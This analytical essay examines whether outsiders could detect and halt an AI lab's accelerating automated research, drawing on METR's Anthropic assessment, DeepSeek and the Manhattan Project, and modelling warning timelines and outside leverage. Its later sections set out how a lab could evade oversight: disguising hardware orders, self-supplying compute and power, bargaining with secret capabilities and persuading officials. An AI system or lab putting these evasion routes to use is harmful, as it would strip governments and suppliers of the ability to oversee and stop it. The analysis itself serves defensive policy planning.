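METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

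METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. An observer who tracked only the size of Anthropic's training runs would therefore have been unlikely to notice it.

Experiment compute may have played a larger part. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

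(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, the lab has a strong incentive to increase its research compute by the same factor, because researchers must test ideas to find out which ones work. Progress then becomes K times as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportion gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

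If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration should have shown up as extra spending on research compute, which can be roughly checked against published figures. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 1.3 times as much on research compute as its usual growth would explain (3.6 times its 2025 rate instead of 2.8). In Tadepalli's model, that much extra compute would by itself speed up progress by only about 12%. Doubling the pace of software progress by increasing labor and compute together would require twice as much compute as the trend predicts.

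The check counts somewhat against Tadepalli, but the 2025 figure came from leaked projections, and spending is an imperfect measure of compute. The increase may also have come later, since Anthropic's total compute bill jumped in the third quarter. What staff told METR supports the general argument. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, the researcher said, they were trying far more ideas, and those extra experiments need compute.

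Staff also felt much more productive than the overall result suggests. In informal Slack polls, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra thinks it could fit with models improving only twice as fast, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Allowing for that raises Cotra's estimate of the labor needed from between four and nine times the normal amount to perhaps ten times.

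### The evidence that stayed inside

METR saw other evidence that it found more informative than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of it. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check the analysis behind that conclusion.

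Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. This explanation is weak evidence of an acceleration. A lab that had learned nothing new about speeding up research would have less to hide, but labs protect ordinary trade secrets in the same way.

METR's assessment also didn't verify how Anthropic divides its compute, because the company dropped the planned check. Outsiders still depend on the snapshot of that split that Anthropic published in September. Anthropic also announced then that it planned to embed outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

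METR's companion review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, shows how a public statement can differ from a private one. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported on August 14. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

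This small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. According to Cotra, the policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met this definition. Whether it has depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. If METR's baseline includes an unusually slow stretch, Anthropic could be progressing at twice the baseline and still be below twice its fastest earlier rate.

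### What the public had already heard

Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up its work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

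Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Models had improved less at deciding what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest a next step from the same point. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases, this is not evidence that models had better judgment than researchers in general.

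In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used the code figure to estimate how much faster researchers had become. Suppose, for example, that coding and everything else matter equally to research, and that only coding has increased. Eight times as much code then raises research output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If coding counts for a third, the factor is 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa (2026) tried several models and got a factor of more than 2 from all of them. These estimates assume that each line of code is as good as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

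OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays rose from 3.1 in mid-August to 5.7 by November, which allows a similar estimate. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times its human research labor in August and 6.7 times in November. With experiment compute fixed, the formula for combining labor and compute gives a research pace of 1.8 to 2.0 times the original in August and 2.2 to 2.6 times in November, for σ between 0.71 and 1. These figures are likely too high, because an agent's workday is probably worth less than a person's on average. Even so, a lab could plausibly double its pace of research without any more compute for experiments.

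Many informed readers did not believe the early figures. In November 2025 an Anthropic model's system card, the safety report that comes with a release, said heavy users reported a median speedup of two times. One user of the forum LessWrong, wunan, responded, "I basically just don't believe it". Readers had good reasons for doubt. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR (2026) thought developers had probably become faster by early 2026, but its new data were very weak evidence of how much, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part.

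In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but relied on other evidence. It also criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which is what METR found at Anthropic six months later.

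*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the result surprised METR's own team. One forecaster had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the labs had been telling everyone about the speedup. A system card published about six weeks before METR's report had already put it at 1.5 times or more.

### Whether anyone saw it in the resources

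No supplier, investor or official appears to have reported Anthropic's acceleration based on data about chips, power or money. Google and Amazon supplied much of its compute and had the billing records. Either company may have suspected something and kept quiet. Investors got their clearest warning from what Anthropic wrote in its prospectus.

The accounts in that prospectus did contain a clue, since research had taken a larger share of compute than in 2025. But Anthropic published them on October 26, about a year after the faster growth began, according to METR. The assessment came out ten days later, so even an analyst who interpreted the accounts correctly would have gained little time.

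Revenue was a poor guide because the companies' combined revenue can accelerate even when no single company's does. In the spring of 2026, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The rise may reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, while the other has 10% and keeps growing tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

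Public benchmarks did show faster progress. Anthropic points out that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That is 1.75 times as fast, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. However, the benchmarks could not show the cause. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a trend two to three times as fast on three of its four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. A better training technique could explain this without automated research.

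An outsider needed the labs' statements as well as the benchmarks. By the summer of 2026, someone who took both seriously could have concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research a good deal. Data on chips and power would have added very little to that conclusion.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the model was already in use inside the company in March, when Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about their productivity with it. METR tested the model that month too, so a few outsiders knew about it before the announcement. METR found that it could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

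Nobody seems to have worked out from chips or electricity that such a model was coming. Later guesses put its training at around 10^27 operations, roughly in line with the long-term trend. That is ten times the threshold in the revoked federal order, so officials would have heard about a very large training run if the order had still been in force, but its size would not have suggested a jump in ability. The public got early information from a leak about a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models.

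The jump was also hard to interpret once the model was public. The median person in the March poll estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, asked whether Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely. Anthropic later said the true figure in March was probably somewhat lower than four.

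The jump might also have been a one-off. Anthropic could have built a bigger model than usual, with progress then returning to its old pace. Mowshowitz doubted this but says it was a valid interpretation for anyone who saw only the public models. METR could add newer models that Anthropic was using internally. Those kept to the faster trend and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Outsiders had never seen these models, which were the best evidence for telling an acceleration from a single jump.

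### DeepSeek's R1 and its chips

DeepSeek's case tests whether outsiders can judge a lab's ability from its chips, though it has nothing to do with AI speeding up its own development. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several benchmarks. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in one day as investors wondered whether labs would need as many chips as expected.

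DeepSeek had published the figure that alarmed investors almost a month earlier. In its December report on V3, the model R1 was built on, the company said that training had taken 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. It used 2,048 chips, so the training took about 57 days. The training required roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European Union's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, so a rule based on training compute alone would not have covered one of the most important models of the year.

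DeepSeek's figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and others soon disputed what it implied about the company's resources. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation as the H100, including weaker versions that Nvidia had designed for China. The firm's founder had given a similar number in November 2024, before either model came out. American officials later alleged that DeepSeek had obtained restricted H100s, while Nvidia said the company had used lawfully acquired H800s.

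DeepSeek's account of its training run and SemiAnalysis's estimate could both be true, because the first covers a single run and the second covers how many chips the company had. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of similar speed, it could have trained V3 on them in about 56 hours and used them for the rest of the year on the experiments that made the model so efficient.

DeepSeek is the strongest example in favor of watching chips. An analyst who knew the supply chain had noticed that the company was much better equipped than most people believed, and could reasonably have taken it more seriously as a competitor. But the number of chips did not show how good DeepSeek's algorithms were or when it would release a strong model. Most of the world learned that from the models and technical reports DeepSeek chose to publish. If it had kept R1 for its own use, outsiders would have known about some of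 its chips but very little about what it had built with them.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, is the most famous secret project with enormous physical needs. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. Its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew roughly 300 megawatts, which is close to Epoch AI's first estimate for Colossus 2. That was about 1% of the country's electricity at the time. The often-repeated figure of one seventh is too high for the size of the power supply.

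Many people could see parts of this. The Tennessee Valley Authority supplied power, railways delivered materials and thousands of workers moved to new towns. But the country was at war, and aluminum plants in the same region were also using huge amounts of electricity to make metal for aircraft. Another big, secret war plant was not surprising, and people could infer little about its purpose from its power demand.

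In 1943 Senator Harry Truman's committee, which had the authority to investigate waste in military spending, noticed unusual spending on a large project in Washington State, where the government was building reactors to make plutonium. When the committee began asking about it, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, whose department ran the project, told Truman that it was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed to stop asking. He learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945.

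In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov reportedly found a better clue in a library, where he was looking through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make about nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that their work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet bomb program.

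At that point there was no electricity use to detect. The army did not set up the Manhattan Project until August 1942, and construction at Oak Ridge started later. The missing papers were an earlier sign because secrecy began while the work was still small.

However, Flyorov's letter may not have changed much, and historians still debate how far it influenced Stalin. Soviet intelligence already had a British report, obtained from a spy in London, on the feasibility of a bomb, and spies later supplied details of the American design. His inference also depended on scientists having published freely until then. Frontier labs already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, so a gap in their publications is less informative than it was in 1942.

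### How far the cases can be trusted

In all four cases, outsiders learned what a project had achieved from statements, published models, spies or missing papers, not from resource data alone. Only three of the cases are independent, because Mythos Preview was part of Anthropic's acceleration. If resource data revealed such projects half the time, there would still be a one in eight chance of it missing all three, and even if it revealed them 63% of the time, the chance would be 5%.

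The selection of cases is also biased. Anthropic invited METR in, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that it did so while preparing to sell shares to the public. DeepSeek published its models. A lab that wanted to hide its progress would disclose much less, so these cases probably exaggerate how much outsiders can learn from what labs choose to publish. They also leave out any acceleration that nobody discovered.

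Resource data have not had a fair test either. No agency was collecting monthly figures on each lab's compute in 2026, let alone on how much went to customers and how much to research. Outsiders had to rely on press reports, satellite images and accounts that came out months late. Their failure to notice Anthropic's acceleration is weak evidence about what officials could have seen with better records.

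The cases also can't provide a likelihood ratio, because that requires knowing how often the same signs appear when nothing unusual is happening. The labs' statements can be wrong if they rely on staff impressions. In METR's early experiment, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so a lab that relied on such impressions in early 2025 could have announced a speedup that did not exist.

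A better test would need several labs to accept assessments like METR's, including some whose research was not accelerating. Before seeing the results, analysts could study each lab's chips, power use and accounts, and record how fast they thought its research was moving. Comparing their estimates with the assessments would show how often they were right and how many of their reports of acceleration were false.

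## Judging whether a warning would come in time

A warning comes in time only if outsiders can notice a change, work out what it means, decide what to do and do it before the lab reaches independence. Even if they read the signs correctly, these steps take time, and the lab's research keeps getting faster while they work.

### Two clocks

Chan and colleagues' example, in which the pace of research rises tenfold in about 17 months, reduces to a short formula:

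pace = 19 ÷ (19 − t)

Here t is the number of months since AI systems took over all the research, and the pace at the start is 1. The formula stops working at month 19.

Progress would be slower if compute limited it. Forethought simulated a lab whose compute stays fixed and whose research depends equally on labor and experiments. With its median values, each doubling of software quality initially raises the pace by about 3.5%, compared with 31% in Chan and colleagues' example. The table assumes that both percentages stay constant and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months in each case.

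| Month | Fast case: true pace | Fast case: pace in a six-month-old report | Slow case: true pace | Slow case: pace in a six-month-old report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| 17.3 | 11 | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.09 |

In the fast case, an official who reads a six-month-old report in month 17 will think the lab is working at 2.5 times its original pace, when the true figure is about 11. Fresh data can also mislead if the evaluator averages over a long period. METR compared about a year of Anthropic's progress with earlier years. In the fast case, an evaluator who averaged over the past year would report 3.3 times the original pace in month 17. In the slow case, the six-month-old report is almost right because the pace takes five and a half years to double.

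How quickly outsiders can respond depends on how well they have prepared. Suppose a quarterly report takes three months to arrive and another three to interpret, about as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Suppose also that officials need a month to decide and three more to act, the same notice SpaceX must give to end its contract with Anthropic. The whole response then takes ten months. If the report shows a lab working at 1.5 times its original pace, the lab in the fast case will have reached seven times that original pace when the response takes effect. If the report shows that the pace has already doubled, the response will take effect after month 19, when the formula no longer gives a meaningful result.

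With monthly figures and a plan agreed beforehand, officials might respond in two months. If the pace doubled, they could then act when it had reached only 2.5 times its original level.

To finish before the pace reaches ten, the ten-month response has to start from a sign that dates from a pace of 1.6 or less. METR's plausible range for Anthropic was 1.3 to 3, so even evaluators inside the company could not tell whether it had passed that point. (Anthropic's position on this curve is unknown in any case, because the example begins with full automation and people still do much of the company's research.)

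Both cases also assume that full automation doesn't change the pace of progress on the first day. Forethought expects the pace to jump by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. A report from just before such a jump would be badly wrong, even if progress hardly accelerated afterwards. Forethought's simulation gives a fully automated lab about a 60% chance of making more than three years' progress in under a year, and about a 40% chance of doing so within four months. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

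### How long each round of research takes

The formula treats progress as continuous, but a lab improves its models in rounds. The length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, greatly affects outsiders' chances of being warned in time.

Suppose each round doubles software quality and takes at least two months. The first three doublings take about ten and a half months, as in the fast case. After that, every doubling takes two months, so the pace stays at 2.25 times that of the first doubling. By month 17, software has doubled about six times instead of nine, and a six-month-old report of the pace is still accurate.

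Ord finds it plausible that a real explosion would level off in this way. AI systems would shorten the rounds as far as they could, and progress would then continue at a high but steady rate until software approached its limits. Outsiders could measure a steady rate more easily, but it might still be too fast for them to respond in time. At ten times the human pace, the lab would make more than eight years' worth of human-pace progress during a ten-month response.

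Doubling time alone would not show how close a lab was to its shortest possible round. A lab that doubles software quality in one-month rounds has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two-month rounds. Ord suggests that governments might require labs to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. Officials could use these figures to check their own timetable, since a quarterly report would cover one round if rounds take three months but about six if they take two weeks.

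### When the lab would need more from outside

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of feedback by what AI systems improve. It describes its probabilities as very rough.

| Feedback | Main delay | Chance that it could accelerate progress by itself | What the lab would need from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: better algorithms, data and methods | About three months to train a new model, less for later improvements to it | About 50% | Possibly nothing new |
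| Chip technology: better chip designs and manufacturing methods | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | About 65% | Chip makers' expertise and production lines |
| Chip production: robots that build and run chip factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% | Materials, machinery, power and many industrial partners |

The feedback most likely to accelerate progress is therefore also the slowest and the most dependent on outside help. Forethought expects labs to automate software research first, because it is entirely digital and they already have the data. Chip research is harder to automate, partly because specialists outside the AI labs pass much of the knowledge from master to apprentice.

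The timing of a surge in physical demand would depend on how much progress software improvements could produce. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress. The lab and its partners would then have to expand chip production from the beginning, and outsiders would have years to see the factories being built.

In another scenario, a software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold improvement. That is ten doublings, which take just under 18 months in the fast case. By the time demand surged, research would already be running at more than ten times its original pace. New chips would still take months and new factories years, so outsiders would regain some time to respond, but the lab would already have much better AI than anyone else.

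Outsiders would have the least time if software improved a millionfold or more before slowing down. Forethought thinks the resulting technology could greatly shorten the delays in making chips and building factories, so even the physical stage might go quickly.

Demand would rise much earlier if Whitfill and Wu's low estimate of the elasticity of substitution is right, because the lab would have to buy chips before its research could speed up much. Suppliers would see the orders in time to limit the acceleration by refusing them.

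A lab also has some choice about when to order. Forethought expects a developer in a hurry to use the quickest improvements first and turn to hardware as those run out. A lab that planned further ahead would order factories and power years early, when outsiders would struggle to tell the order from ordinary growth.

### Whether a lab has to show itself

The argument that a lab must reveal itself before it becomes independent relies on these slow physical steps. Software improvements will eventually reach a limit, and to keep accelerating after that, a lab would need chips, factories and electricity that other people control. It would have to ask for them while it still depended on those people. Forethought thinks the owners of the semiconductor supply chain would have significant indirect power at that stage. They are spread across several countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and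 the Netherlands, so the lab would have trouble keeping its request secret.

One weakness of this warning is that the lab could achieve a lot before it asked for more chips, power or money. Forethought estimates that software improvements alone might produce about four more jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A lab that had secretly made even one or two of them could have a strong bargaining position. It might offer a government better cyber defenses, or a chip maker designs that its competitors couldn't match, and threaten to take them elsewhere.

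The lab could also offer suppliers a share of the gains. Suppose five companies could each provide what the lab needs, and each has an 80% chance of refusing on principle. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 33%, so the lab will probably find a partner. Refusal is more likely to stop the lab where it has few alternative suppliers, as in advanced chip manufacturing. But a supplier that is hard to replace could also demand the largest share of the gains, and several of Anthropic's suppliers already own part of the company.

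By the time a warning came, officials might not want to stop the lab. Stix and colleagues describe how governments could come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and advice without anyone having planned to take power. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to a frontier system could use it to persuade key decision-makers. An official who relied on the lab's system to assess the lab would have trouble noticing either problem.

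These replies have weaknesses too. An offer of advanced chip designs is itself a warning, at least to whoever receives it. A supplier would have reason to distrust any promise the lab had to keep after becoming independent, when nobody could enforce it, so a careful supplier would demand payment in advance or keep control of something the lab still needed.

Faster AI research also doesn't necessarily give a lab this kind of strength. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad abilities that affect the wider economy. A lab could improve very quickly at the narrow abilities while its systems remained mediocre at negotiating, running factories or advising a president. It would then reach the physical stage with a strong research program but little extra bargaining power.

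The argument is therefore strongest for a lab that needs new factories before it can do much outside its own field. It offers little reassurance if software alone can produce a system that is good at persuasion, hacking and military planning, because the lab might not need to ask for anything until it was dangerous to refuse.

### What outsiders could still withhold

Outsiders' leverage depends on whether the lab is using machines it already has or trying to get more. The speeds in the table are rough judgments, based mainly on contract terms and on how long it takes to get chips, go through the courts and finish construction.

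| What outsiders could withhold | While the lab uses its existing compute | Once it needs new chips or factories | How quickly it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future chips | Little effect, except on deliveries already due | Strong, if other makers also refuse | Days to stop a shipment, then weeks or months before the lab misses the chips |
| Cloud access | Very strong over rented machines, none over machines the lab owns | Strong, until the lab has enough data centers of its own | Minutes in practice, but perhaps 90 days if the provider has to give notice |
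| Power | Strong where a site depends on the grid | Strong for new sites, weaker if the lab builds its own plants | Hours to disconnect a site, but months if a court has to decide |
| Credit | Little effect on a lab with large reserves | Considerable, because factories are expensive | When the money runs out, possibly after more than a year |
| Permits | Little, unless officials can revoke one | Strong over new construction | At once for an unbuilt site, often months for one in use |

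Cloud providers and utilities could switch off a lab's machines quickly, but they might have to wait months for the right to do so. A government with the necessary legal authority could remove most of that delay by ordering the provider to act. Without such an order, a provider that cut off a lab on suspicion might owe the lab a great deal of money.

A lab can reduce this leverage long before it accelerates. It can build its own data centers, install turbines and raise enough cash for a year or two, all of which also make sense for an ordinary company that is short of compute. It can also spread its work across several cloud providers. If it rents equal amounts from four and one cuts it off, it keeps three quarters of its compute. In the fast case, even a lab that lost half its compute might keep accelerating, though from a lower pace.

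Refusal would be most effective if several outsiders acted at once, and they would need someone to coordinate them. Cloud providers could switch off the machines the lab was using, while chip makers refused to sell it replacements and officials stopped it from moving the work to a new site. If they acted months apart, the lab would have time to adapt to each refusal before the next.

### Being noticed, understood and stopped

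Outsiders have noticed Anthropic's acceleration but only partly understand it. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The measurements may therefore get worse as the need for them grows.

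Better measurements would not settle the most important question, which is whether progress is heading for an explosion. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about how progress depends on ability. Even monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, which look alarming, are compatible with growth that never heads towards infinity. Officials who wait to understand what kind of growth they are seeing may not find out until it is too late to act.

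Legislators also need to decide what they are trying to prevent before a warning arrives. Lorica raises the question of what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. If legislators start debating that only after a warning, the debate alone could take longer than the fast case allows.

Most of this work can be done beforehand. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much a lab's capabilities may increase in a given period, and arrange with data center operators to pause particular research workloads. They warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he lists several reasons why it might not happen. Chan and colleagues cite a tentative extrapolation in which AI systems can complete months-long research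 projects by mid-2028, which would still leave less than two years to prepare.

A pause agreed in advance would also let officials act on weaker evidence, because it does less harm than closing a lab. If an unnecessary two-week pause were a twentieth as bad as missing a real acceleration, officials could justify one given about a 5% chance that an acceleration was under way. They could use the two weeks to examine the lab's records and interview its researchers. OpenAI's own pauses in 2026 suggest that a lab can survive an interruption that long. To prevent misuse, the law would need to limit how often officials could order a pause and require an independent review each time.
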